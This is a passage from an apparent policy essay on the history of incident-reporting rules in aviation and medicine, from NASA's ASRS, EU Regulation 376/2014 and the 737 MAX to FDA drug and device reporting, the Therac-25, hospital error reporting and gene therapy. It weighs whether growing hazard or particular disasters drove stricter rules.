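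United had set up a Flight Safety Awareness Program that January. Pilots could report hazards to the company without giving their names, and the company promised not to punish them or volunteer their identities to outsiders. The crew used the program. United contacted the FAA's staff at Dulles tower and came to believe that controllers would hold back this clearance until a flight was about 30 nautical miles out. United also asked several of its pilots to read the chart, and all read it correctly. It therefore saw no need to make recommendations to the FAA, but it warned its own crews that "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own, and that they should check every minimum altitude before descending.

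TWA's pilots did not get that warning. The NTSB called it "most unfortunate" that nobody had been able to report and investigate the incident freely, because doing so might have spread United's advice across the industry.

The FAA had already received similar warnings, though this story is usually told as one about a warning that stayed inside a company. The US Air Force had questioned the FAA's approach procedures in 1967. TWA itself wrote in July 1970 that clearances without an altitude were potentially disastrous. That December the FAA cautioned its controllers about the misunderstanding, but it cancelled the notice the following June. FAA witnesses later testified that they had not known pilots might misread the phrase, and the NTSB found that the evidence contradicted them. As at Davis-Besse, the regulator had the information and did too little with it.

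Still, unlike the earlier letters, United's report described a mistake that a crew had actually made at a particular place. No rule required anyone to pass the report on. Crews had to report faulty navigation equipment, but the FAA had no formal system for reporting unsafe procedures around airports. Witnesses said that pilots and controllers kept quiet about such hazards because they feared punishment, and asked for a system that gave immunity to people who reported them.

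### Why NASA collects the reports

The FAA announced a reporting programme in May 1975, while the NTSB was still investigating. Its circular invited pilots, controllers and anyone else to report hazards to the FAA. An obvious weakness was that the FAA could also fine those people or suspend their licences.

In August the FAA agreed that NASA would collect the reports instead. NASA already studied human error in flight and had no power over licences. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for it and provides the immunity, while NASA sets its policy and runs it.

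Reporters give their names and contact details on part of the form so that analysts can call them with questions. NASA then returns that part with a date stamp as proof of filing and removes identifying details from the rest. Analysts send alerts about urgent hazards to whoever can fix them, and put many reports in a public database. In 1996 NASA said it had processed more than 338,000 reports without breaching any reporter's confidentiality.

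The legal protection has two parts. FAA rules bar the agency from using an ASRS report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone. The FAA also waives the penalty for some violations it discovers by other means. Suppose a pilot climbs above her assigned altitude and a controller notices. The FAA can use the radar record to find that she broke the rules. But if she reported the incident to NASA within ten days, she normally faces no fine or suspension, although the violation stays on her record.

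A pilot gets this waiver only if she broke the rule inadvertently, the event does not show that she is unqualified or incompetent, and the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA forwards reports about them to the authorities with the names attached. People who hold up ASRS as a model sometimes assume that its protection is broader than this.

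It has still been enough to attract reports. The system now usually gets over 10,000 a month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

| Reports received | March 1996 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots (2026 figure includes air taxi pilots) | 1,815 | 4,695 |
| Private and other general aviation pilots | 637 | 1,418 |
| Air traffic controllers | 83 | 266 |
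| Cabin crew, mechanics, military and others (2026 figure includes dispatchers) | 33 | 2,467 |
| Total | 2,568 | 8,846 |

Reports from flight attendants grew fastest. In 1996, NASA was trying to get more reports from cabin crew and mechanics, and in February 2026 flight attendants alone sent 1,302. No law required these reports, and the increase alone is weak evidence about whether flying became more dangerous.

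NASA issued 36 alerts in February 2026, about one for every 250 reports. It does not verify the reports, which are voluntary and may be wrong or self-serving. The collision over Washington in January 2025 has made it harder to tell whether confidential reporting saves lives.

Companies have set up similar programmes with the FAA's approval. Staff report to a joint committee of the company, the regulator and often a union. Members of the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a shared programme for smaller operators, filed 1,072 reports in the first half of 2025. The monthly number fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that flying had become safer or that the winter peak had passed, but acknowledges that fewer people might be taking part.

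### Europe makes near misses reportable

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority made reporting compulsory from 1976. Its Mandatory Occurrence Reporting Scheme required pilots, engineers and controllers to report events that endangered an aircraft or could have done so. The authority said it would not normally prosecute people for accidental breaches of the law that it learned about only from their reports, unless they had been grossly negligent. In 1982 Britain added a voluntary confidential programme modelled on ASRS, because people were still reluctant to report their own mistakes to the compulsory one.

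The European Union made reporting compulsory in a 2003 directive, which each member state had to write into its own law. States could also add a voluntary system. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) replaced the directive with rules that apply directly in member states, and Britain kept the regulation in its own law after leaving the Union.

The regulation covers any event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could do so if nobody corrects it. It applies only if the event may pose a significant risk and falls into a listed category, such as near collisions, maintenance problems or air traffic control mistakes. Individuals must report these events, including pilots, controllers, designers, mechanics and the people who refuel or de-ice aircraft. They have 72 hours after learning of an event to report it, usually to their employer, who then has another 72 hours to tell the authorities.

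Employers must also analyse the reports. If they find a safety risk, they must send the authorities preliminary results, normally within 30 days, and final results within three months. This addresses the failure at Davis-Besse and Dulles more directly than a shorter deadline would, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will read the analysis carefully.

Lawmakers paired mandatory reporting with a "just culture". An employer may not punish staff on the basis of a report except for wilful misconduct or a severe and obvious disregard of risk. States should not bring proceedings over accidental breaches that they learn about solely through a report, unless national criminal law provides otherwise. Injured people can still sue. Anyone who deliberately hides an event they had to report loses this protection and faces penalties.

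Every employer, every member state and the EU's aviation safety agency must also run a voluntary reporting system for events that the mandatory one might miss.

If the United crew had flown their approach under these rules, the captain would very probably have had to report the mistake as a collision-related event within 72 hours of realising it. The authorities would have received the report within another 72 hours. The two flights were six weeks apart, so there would have been time to warn other airlines if somebody had recognised the danger. In the United States today, the same crew would probably have no duty to notify the NTSB, but they could report to NASA or their company, and most likely would.

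| System | Who reports | What it covers | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 830 (US) | Operators | Accidents and listed serious incidents | Immediately |
| FAA rules on mechanical faults (US) | Airlines | Listed failures and defects | 96 hours |
| ASRS (US) | Anyone who chooses to | Any hazard except accidents and crimes | None, but ten days to qualify for the waiver |
| Regulation 376/2014 (EU) | Named groups of staff, then employers | Accidents, incidents and near misses that may pose a significant risk | 72 hours, then another 72 |

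The European change is the clearest tightening of incident reporting in aviation since the 1930s. It requires more people to report a wider range of events by a fixed deadline. The tightening did not extend to publication, since the public gets mostly aggregated figures.

No single crash prompted the 2014 regulation. Lawmakers noted in its preamble that the rate of fatal accidents had stayed fairly constant for a decade, but that the number could rise as traffic grew and aircraft became more complex. This reasoning is close to Strad's claim that wider use brings stricter reporting, although lawmakers may have had other reasons that they were unwilling to publish.

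### After the 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor led an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

The first crash also followed a near miss. The day before, another Lion Air crew flying the same aircraft had encountered the same fault and regained control by switching off the motor that moved the tail. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's maintenance entry left out the most alarming symptoms, including a stall warning that had continued for most of the flight. Mechanics worked on the problems described in the entry and returned the aircraft to service. Indonesia already had rules on reporting serious incidents, but the next crew took off without knowing what had happened on the previous flight.

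In 2017 Boeing engineers discovered that an alert meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. The company also kept this from the FAA and the airlines until after the first crash.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers of airliners must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA when seeking approval for a design, including details of any system that can act on the flight controls without a pilot's command. A company that knowingly fails to do so risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Much like Part 21 of the nuclear rules, this duty concerns hazards in a design rather than events in service. The act did not change the list of incidents in Part 830.

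The Act also required the FAA to make manufacturers adopt safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding hazards, judging the risk and checking that the remedy works. Airlines had needed them since 2018. In April 2024 the FAA extended the requirement to charter companies, air tour operators and the main aircraft manufacturers, and gave existing charter and tour operators until May 2027 to comply. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (2026) still lists the change among the issues facing its members this year.

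A safety management system must include a confidential way for employees to report hazards. The FAA thus requires thousands of companies to have roughly what United set up voluntarily in January 1974. If a company finds a hazard that a business it works with could fix, it must now warn that business. The company does not have to send its employees' reports to the FAA.

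## Medicine

In the United States, drug companies, device makers, hospitals and scientists testing gene therapies report failures under different laws. The reporting rules for drugs have mostly tightened since 1962, while those for devices tightened until the mid-1990s and then loosened. Hospitals still have no general federal duty to report harm from their own mistakes.

### Drugs

In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the powder in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. No law required safety tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the stock only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. The next year Congress required companies to show the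 FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But companies still did not have to tell the agency when a drug already on sale harmed patients.

The reporting duty came after thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957. It damaged the limbs or organs of at least 10,000 babies whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. Its maker, Grünenthal, had received reports of nerve damage in adults since 1959, but no German law required the company to pass them on. Most Americans escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, repeatedly refused to approve the drug without better evidence. Senator Estes Kefauver's bill, which was mainly about drug prices, was close to failing when newspapers published Kelsey's story in July 1962. Congress passed a rewritten version that October.

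Congress passed the 1962 amendments in response to thalidomide, a drug the United States had never approved. The amendments are best known for making companies prove that their drugs work, but they also created a duty for companies to record patients' experience with approved drugs, including adverse reactions, and report it to the FDA.

The modern form of the duty dates from 1985. A company must alert the FDA within 15 days of learning of a serious reaction that is unexpected, meaning that the drug's label does not list it. For example, if a heart drug's label lists severe bleeding but not liver failure, the company has 15 days to report that a patient has been hospitalized with liver failure. It can leave a hospitalization for severe bleeding until its next periodic report, which may be up to a year away. The rule gives priority to reactions the FDA doesn't yet know about, even when a known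 reaction is just as dangerous.

The 1985 rule also covered reactions abroad. That summer Eli Lilly pleaded guilty to charges that included failing to tell the FDA about overseas deaths among people who had taken its arthritis drug Oraflex. The court fined it $25,000, very little for a company of that size.

Later changes both loosened and tightened the rules. In 1997 the FDA shortened the deadline from 15 working days to 15 calendar days, but it also stopped requiring alerts when a known serious reaction became more frequent. In 2006 Congress required similar reporting for dietary supplements and many medicines sold without a prescription. One reason was that Metabolife, which sold a slimming product containing the stimulant ephedra, had withheld more than 13,000 customer complaints from the FDA until 2002.

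All these duties fall on companies. American doctors may report a bad reaction to a drug, but no general federal law makes them.

Thalidomide had been sold widely in Britain, yet the country still relied on doctors to report voluntarily. In May 1964 its new Committee on Safety of Drugs wrote to every doctor and dentist, asking them to report suspected drug reactions on prepaid yellow cards. The committee promised confidentiality, and ministers promised never to use a report to discipline a doctor or question the cost of a prescription. Doctors therefore had a safe harbour 12 years before NASA began collecting reports from pilots. Drug companies later had to report as a condition of their licences, but the Yellow Card scheme has stayed voluntary for doctors.

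The scheme also began taking reports from patients in 2005. Some evidence suggests that patients notice things that staff miss. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department in which staff reports identified the most new incidents, but patients and their families also identified some.

Vaccines are the main exception to the American rule that reporting is voluntary for doctors. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 requires anyone who gives certain vaccines to report specified reactions, such as a severe allergic reaction within a set time after the injection. Congress passed it to protect the vaccine supply after lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had driven several manufacturers out of the market, not because vaccines had become more dangerous. The Act set up a compensation fund for injured children and limited lawsuits against manufacturers, and reporting was part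 of that bargain. It set no specific penalty for doctors who failed to report.

### Devices before 1990

Congress first gave the FDA broad power over medical devices in 1976, after injuries from the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The law authorised the FDA to set up a reporting system, and the agency took eight years to do so. The first rule, which took effect in December 1984, required manufacturers and importers to report any death or serious injury that a device might have caused. It also covered near misses, requiring them to report any malfunction that could cause death or serious injury if it happened again.

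Hospitals, where most of these events happened, did not have to report them to anyone. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, asked a national sample of hospitals about problems with ten kinds of device during 1984, just before the rule took effect. GAO's *Medical Devices* (1986) found that 99% of the problems had never reached the FDA. Staff had reported roughly half of them to an outside organisation, usually the manufacturer or distributor, mostly by word of mouth. Even when a problem had injured a patient, they told an outside organisation less than half the time. Slightly more than half of the professionals surveyed did not know that the FDA had a voluntary reporting system.

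GAO expected the new rule to help only slightly, because manufacturers cannot report problems they have not heard about. It proposed that the FDA recruit a representative sample of hospitals to report voluntarily, reasoning that the agency could spot patterns without hearing of every fault. The health department replied that it had tried something similar in 1980 and that hospitals had been reluctant to take part.

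Manufacturers did not report reliably either. In testimony to Congress, GAO (1989) said that in any given year only about a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report did so. GAO could not tell how many of the others were breaking the rule and how many had nothing to report.

### The Therac-25

Accidents with a radiation therapy machine show how this gap affected patients. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company that also designed nuclear reactors, installed 11 Therac-25 machines in American and Canadian clinics. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events from lawsuits and official records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

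The Therac-25 could treat shallow tumours with electrons or deeper ones with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam about 100 times stronger than the one for electron treatment, with a metal target and a filter between the beam and the patient. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The great danger was that the strong beam would fire while the turntable was in the wrong position. AECL's earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits that prevented this, but the company left many such safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

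The first known overdose happened in Marietta, Georgia, on 3 June 1985. A 61-year-old woman felt intense heat during treatment, and about two weeks later her skin was peeling. The hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, while a typical dose is about 200. He called AECL to ask whether the machine could fire without spreading its beam, and the company's engineers told him it could not. The patient sued, and AECL had official notice by November. As far as Leveson and Turner could determine, nobody reported the accident to the FDA until after two more overdoses the following spring.

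The second overdose happened in Hamilton, Ontario, that July. This time AECL informed the regulators. It blamed a faulty switch, though it could not reproduce the failure, and claimed that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. It wrote to tell American clinics to check the equipment's position by eye, but did not mention that anyone had been hurt.

In December 1985 a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns on her hip. The staff considered several explanations and X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wire pattern with the burns. On 31 January 1986 they wrote to AECL. The company replied with two pages of reasons why its machine could not have caused the burns, and added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage".

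On 21 March an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, then changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If an operator corrected the entry within that time, one part of the software moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the settings for X-rays. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and an underdose. The operator was used to harmless error messages, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient had already felt something like an electric shock and was getting up when the second dose hit him, and he died five months later.

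AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, said they told him they knew of no other overdoses. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, and four days later the machine gave another man a fatal overdose. Hager and the operator then worked out that the error depended on typing speed, and practised until they could trigger it at will. AECL reported the accident to the FDA on 15 April, and the FDA declared the machine defective on 2 May.

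The Therac-20 contained the same software error. At the University of Chicago, that model had been blowing fuses since it arrived, up to three times a week whenever a new class of students began using it. After hearing about the accidents in Tyler, Frank Borger, a physicist there, eventually traced the blown fuses to the students' unusual ways of correcting their entries. The machine's protective circuits had prevented any injury, so for years the staff had treated the blown fuses as a nuisance and not as a precursor to a fatal accident.

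A reporting duty on hospitals would probably not have saved the men in Tyler. The law that Congress passed in 1990 would have required the Yakima hospital to report a serious injury to the manufacturer, which it did anyway. The FDA would have received only a half-yearly summary from the hospital, due that July, which was too late. A summary mentioning the Marietta case would have reached the FDA earlier, by 1 January 1986. But the staff there were slow to accept that the machine had caused the burns, and somebody at the FDA would have had to connect one line in a summary with the accident in Hamilton. A duty on AECL to tell every clinic about every suspected overdose would have been more useful. Leveson and Turner credit the clinics that used the machine with discovering its faults and pushing a slow manufacturer to fix them.

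Reporting also did not end the accidents. The machine in Yakima overdosed a second patient in January 1987, eight months after the FDA declared it defective, while the agency and AECL were still exchanging repair plans. It was February before the FDA asked AECL to tell customers to stop using the machine for routine treatment.

### Adding the hospitals, then dropping the distributors

In the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, Congress extended the duty to distributors and to hospitals, nursing homes and other facilities. From November 1991, facilities had ten working days to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer. Some injuries had to be reported only if they needed immediate treatment, until a 1992 amendment removed that condition. The FDA's 1995 rules added foreign manufacturers, which the 1984 rule had not covered because it applied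 only to firms that had to register with the agency.

The same rules gave manufacturers more time for most reports. Congress then loosened the reporting requirements in the FDA Modernization Act of 1997, according to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting Regulation History*. Distributors now only had to keep records of complaints, companies no longer had to certify each year how many reports they had filed, and hospitals had to send summaries half as often.

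| From | Manufacturers | Hospitals and other facilities | Distributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1984 | Five days by telephone for deaths and serious injuries, 15 working days for malfunctions | No duty | No duty |
| 1991 to 1993 | As before | Ten working days, and a summary every six months | Ten working days |
| July 1996 | 30 days for most events, five working days for those needing urgent action | As before | As before |
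| February 1998 | As before | Ten working days, and a summary every year | Keep records |

The reporting requirement for hospitals worked poorly. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) found about 5,000 deaths between 1992 and 1995 that manufacturers had reported but hospitals and other facilities had not, although the law may have required them to. The FDA could have fined these facilities, but it did not issue final reporting rules for them until December 1995. Manufacturers sent almost four times as many reports in the four years from 1991 as in the previous four, though GAO could not determine how much of this increase came from hospitals reporting more to manufacturers.

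The FDA could not keep up with the reports the law produced. It read those about deaths and serious injuries first and left almost 50,000 malfunction reports unread for nearly two years. The malfunctions were near misses, and reports of them could have warned the FDA before anybody was hurt.

### The reports that the public could not see

About 15 people at the FDA reviewed device reports in those years. Larry Kessler, then an FDA official, told Kaiser Health News that many reports were so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing" (*Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, 2019). His solution was to let manufacturers apply for an exemption that allowed them to send a spreadsheet every few months, instead of a separate report on each event, for problems the FDA already understood well.

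Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, wrote in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the agency had granted 108 of these exemptions since 1997. Manufacturers still had to report, and the FDA received their figures in spreadsheets, but these did not go into MAUDE, the public database that doctors and engineers searched for faults.

In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. Staplers cut and seal tissue in one movement, and a patient can bleed to death if one fails on a large blood vessel. A surgeon who looked up staplers after one jammed during an operation found nothing, although more than two-thirds of the leading surgeons he surveyed had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had. Robert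 Califf, a former commissioner of the FDA, told Kaiser Health News that he had never heard of the programme.

Other exemptions let makers of pelvic mesh file one public "injury" report with an attached spreadsheet listing as many as 1,175 patients from lawsuits. Companies could also summarise deaths recorded in patient registries, and one maker of heart valves had reported more than 1,800 deaths this way since 2016.

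The FDA began winding down the main programme in 2017 and formally ended it in June 2019, three months after the investigation appeared. It also released 5.7 million of the hidden reports. Of the six measures of strictness, the exemptions mainly loosened publication. The FDA also lost some detail, though it argued that the exemptions freed its reviewers to look for new dangers.

This argument had some merit, and the FDA still acts on it. Its Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program, which began in 2018, lets manufacturers of many devices report malfunctions in public quarterly summaries, though they must still report each death and serious injury individually. According to MedTech Dive, a trade publication, there are more than two million device reports a year, most of them about malfunctions, and nobody could read that many closely.

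### Hospital care

In November 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, published a report on medical errors. *To Err Is Human* estimated that they killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. Critics doubted the figures, which the institute had extrapolated from two studies of patients' records, but even the lower one exceeded the number of American road deaths that year.

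The report asked for two separate systems. The first would require hospitals throughout the country to report deaths and serious harm to their state government in a standard form, so that the public could hold them to account. In the second, hospitals would voluntarily report near misses and minor harm so that people could learn from them, and Congress would protect those reports from use in lawsuits.

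President Clinton backed the plan in February 2000, but the American Medical Association and the American Hospital Association opposed its mandatory half. They argued that staff who feared lawsuits and punishment would hide their mistakes, and pointed to the success of confidential reporting in aviation. Consumer groups replied that hospitals had always been able to report voluntarily but seldom did.

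Congress passed only the half that doctors and hospitals wanted, which was voluntary, confidential reporting. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital may send reports to a private "patient safety organization", which analyses them and suggests improvements. Courts generally cannot make the hospital or the organization give this material to an injured patient. The Act provides for a fine of up to $10,000 for disclosing a confidential report, but no penalty for failing to file one.

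Several things probably explain this outcome. Doctors and hospitals are organised in every congressional district, while most people harmed by a medical error never learn of it. Members of Congress who disagreed bitterly about malpractice lawsuits could all accept a law that did not change patients' existing rights to sue. The harm was spread over thousands of hospitals, one patient at a time, so no single event forced a vote. The professions' argument about fear was also reasonable, although hospital reporting systems miss most harm even when reports are confidential, as discussed in the comparison of compulsory and confidential systems.

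The Act left states free to make their own rules. About a third required some reporting in 1999, and about half did by the mid-2010s. Pennsylvania's 2002 law is among the strictest. Hospitals must report serious events within 24 hours, as well as near misses, or risk a fine of $1,000 a day. Minnesota followed in 2003 with a list of 27 events that should never happen, such as surgery on the wrong body part, and it publishes each named hospital's results.

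Other states have short lists of reportable events, or none. Researchers cannot simply add up the figures from Pennsylvania and Minnesota, because the two states count different things. In their CSET paper on hybrid reporting, Dixon and Frase attribute these differences to the lack of a national framework.

### The duty of candour in England

Since 2010, hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) have had to report deaths and severe harm from safety incidents to the national authorities. A public inquiry then examined years of neglect at Stafford Hospital, where managers had ignored complaints from staff and families. The inquiry's chairman, Robert Francis, recommended in 2013 that the law require hospitals to be open with the people they harm.

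The duty of candour took effect for NHS bodies in November 2014 and for other healthcare providers the following April. If an unexpected incident kills a patient or causes them moderate or severe harm, the hospital must tell the patient or family as soon as it reasonably can. It must explain what it knows, apologise, and follow up in writing. An apology is not by itself an admission of liability.

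The English rule gives injured patients a right to an explanation from the hospital, but the hospital doesn't have to give one to the state. Pennsylvania similarly requires written notice to the patient within seven days. The US federal Act of 2005, by contrast, lets hospitals keep their analysis of an error from the patient. The English rule does little to help other hospitals learn, since families have no means of warning them, and it doesn't cover near misses.

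The penalties in England are small. Breaking the main part of the duty is a criminal offence, but the maximum fine is £2,500. The first prosecution came only in 2020, when a court fined the hospital trust in Plymouth £1,600, plus costs, for being slow to explain and apologise for what had happened to a woman who died after a procedure there.

### Gene therapy

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a rare liver disease that he controlled with drugs and diet. In September 1999 he volunteered for a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Researchers injected him with a modified virus carrying a working copy of the gene he lacked, and he died four days later.

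The researchers reported his death promptly, but investigators found that the team had not properly reported earlier signs of trouble, including liver damage in previous volunteers that should have paused the trial. Researchers were supposed to send such reports to both the FDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research. The FDA required the reports by law and kept them confidential, while the NIH required them as a condition of funding and discussed them in public.

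After the death, NIH asked researchers who were using the same type of virus to check their records. They listed 691 serious adverse events. NIH rules required them to report these events, but the rules set no fixed deadline and NIH did little to enforce them, and the researchers had reported only 39. They had sent some of the other 652 to the FDA, and the treatment had not necessarily caused those events, since the patients were often very ill.

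The agencies tightened supervision in 2000, and NIH set firm deadlines the following year. Researchers had 15 days to report a serious and unexpected event that the treatment might have caused, or seven days if it was fatal or life-threatening. The old rule had asked for immediate reports of every serious event. The new one covered fewer events, but researchers were much more likely to obey it. In 2004 NIH opened a public database of trials and adverse events. In 2005 the university and a partner hospital together paid just over $1 million to settle the government's claims about the trial, without admitting wrongdoing.

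By 2018 the FDA had approved the first gene therapies for sale, and hundreds of trials were under way. That August, the heads of the FDA and NIH argued that the field no longer needed special treatment. In April 2019 NIH stopped reviewing trials separately and stopped requiring researchers to send it reports of adverse events, which had been a source of information for the public. Researchers must still report adverse events to the FDA within seven or 15 days, as they must for any experimental drug.

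### Which tracks fit the claimed pattern

Drug reporting best fits the pattern of reporting duties tightening as use grows. Companies had no duty to report in 1961, but the duty expanded to cover most of what a pharmacy sells, during decades when people came to take far more medicines. Even so, most of the large changes followed a disaster or a company's concealment, and doctors in the United States and Britain still had almost no duty to report.

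Reporting rules for medical devices tightened until the mid-1990s. After that, the spread of devices helped to loosen them, because it produced more reports than the FDA could read. In hospital care, an estimate that medical errors killed at least 44,000 patients a year led to only a voluntary federal reporting system, although about half the states required reporting.

Gene therapy is evidence against the claim, because NIH watched the field most closely when few people had received the treatment and dropped its special reports as use spread. A defender could answer that the estimated worst case had shrunk, since scientists had once feared outcomes such as an engineered virus that passed from patient to patient. That is a fair reply, but it implies that reporting requirements depended on how uncertain the regulator was. The 15-day rule for unexpected reactions and the summaries for well-known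 device faults fit the same pattern. Medical regulators have often demanded the most detail about dangers they did not yet understand, and asked for less once those dangers became familiar, even when people were still dying from them.

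## Did growing hazard or particular disasters tighten the rules?

Strad attributes stricter reporting to a growing ability to do harm. This explanation overlaps with its two rivals, disasters and politics, because an accident can both raise a regulator's estimate of a hazard and weaken a rule's opponents. But the three explanations predict that rules tighten at different times, so the historical record can help distinguish them.

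### Growing hazard

The argument that growing hazard tightened the rules rests on comparing the cost of a report with the damage it might prevent. Suppose a report takes $5,000 of staff time and has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the worst accident. The state should require it if that accident would do more than $5 billion of damage. A report costs about the same at a large reactor as at a small one, but the worst accident at a large reactor could do more damage. As reactors grow, officials who weigh costs against benefits should therefore require reports of increasingly minor events. This is one version of what economists call the public-interest theory of regulation.

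Nuclear power, aviation and medicine all grew. WASH-740, the Atomic Energy Commission's first study of a worst-case reactor accident, estimated in 1957 that an accident at a plant producing 500 megawatts of heat near a large city could cause up to 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. By the mid-1970s new plants were about six times as powerful. A typical airliner of the 1930s carried about 21 passengers, while a Boeing 747 in 1970 could carry more than 350. Airlines flew about 300 million passengers in 1970 and more than 4 billion in 2019. Drugs and medical devices also reached far more patients.

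If growing hazard tightened the rules, they should have become stricter gradually as use grew, even in years without an accident, and loosened only where the hazard shrank.

The official estimates for reactors don't fit this very well. Congress used the 1957 study mainly to settle who would pay after an accident, and capped the industry's liability that year. In the mid-1960s government scientists reworked the study for larger reactors and got much worse figures, up to 45,000 deaths, but the commission kept the work unpublished until 1973. WASH-1400, the 1975 study that Ortega cites, estimated about as many early deaths in the worst case as the 1957 study had. It also estimated that a core would melt once in about 20,000 years of reactor operation. The official estimates therefore made reactors look fairly safe shortly before the reporting rules tightened most sharply.

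Three Mile Island was a good reason to think the true rate was higher than that estimate. American power reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 500 years by March 1979. At one melted core per 20,000 years of operation, the chance of seeing one by then was about 2.5%. The NRC had already withdrawn its support for the study's summary that January, partly because it understated the uncertainty. If a regulator tightened the rules after the accident, we can't tell from the date whether it was reacting to public anger or had learned something about the hazard.

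### Riskier and safer versions of one technology

A different test compares the rules that one country applies, at the same time, to more and less dangerous versions of a technology.

American research reactors produce between a few watts and 20 megawatts of heat, compared with about 3,000 megawatts for a typical power reactor. Only power reactor operators must phone the NRC within one, four or eight hours. Research reactor operators usually have until the next working day, under the conditions of their own licences. However, they must usually submit a written report within 14 days, while power plant operators have 60.

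Aviation is similar. An airline must notify the NTSB of an accident immediately, while someone flying a drone of less than 55 pounds under the FAA's main small-drone rules has ten days to tell the FAA. Under 14 CFR 107.9, they must report only if the flight seriously injured somebody, knocked somebody unconscious or did more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. The drone rule allows much more time, but its property damage threshold is far lower than the $25,000 in Part 830.

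For medical devices, the duty to report deaths and serious injuries is the same for a pacemaker as for a wheelchair. The rules for malfunctions depend more on risk. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to move malfunction reports for most lower-risk devices to quarterly summaries, but kept individual reports for implants, life-support equipment and the highest-risk class. When the FDA set up its voluntary summary programme in 2018, it generally excluded kinds of device it had listed for less than two years, regardless of their risk.

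In each pair, the more dangerous version faces a stricter rule on at least one measure, which supports the hazard explanation. This evidence is weaker than it looks because regulators may also have been more lenient with research reactors and drone pilots for practical reasons. Universities run most research reactors, with small staffs and budgets, and drone pilots are numerous and hard to supervise.

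### Disasters

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why a problem that experts have known about for years can suddenly lead to a law. Officials can attend to only a few problems at once, and advocates work out solutions long before anyone in power wants them. A disaster or a change of government opens a "window" in which advocates can attach their solution to a problem that officials now care about. Windows close quickly because attention moves on or legislators feel they have done enough.

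Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defines a focusing event as a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and officials learn of at about the same time. It examines congressional testimony after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The events had more effect where an organised group was ready to use them. Seismologists and engineers used earthquakes to press for better preparation, but hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates.

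If particular disasters tightened the rules, tightenings should cluster within a few years of disasters, with little change or some loosening in between. Each new duty should also address the failure that the disaster exposed. This second prediction is less likely to hold by coincidence. It holds for Three Mile Island, where a call to a closed office was followed by a one-hour reporting rule and a centre staffed day and night. It also holds for the 737 MAX, where Boeing left a system out of the pilots' manuals and Congress then made manufacturers disclose such systems to the FAA.

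Thalidomide fits less neatly, because the 1962 law's demand for proof that a drug works had nothing to do with the harm thalidomide did. Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010), shows that the agency's staff had developed many of the law's requirements during the 1950s. The disaster largely explains why the law passed in 1962, but much of its content already existed, as Kingdon's account would predict.

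*Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) cites a large literature for the idea that crises produce regulation. It is the concluding chapter of *Policy Shock*, a volume on how rich democracies responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. The responses it describes ranged from cosmetic changes that hid inaction to tighter standards and reorganised agencies. According to an outline by Balleisen (2014), the project had separate studies of nuclear accidents for the United States, for Germany and France, and for Japan. This is a good design because every country learns of the same accident. A disaster may get a government's attention without determining what it does next. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, for example, Germany decided to close all its reactors, while France kept most of its own running.

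### Who pays for a report

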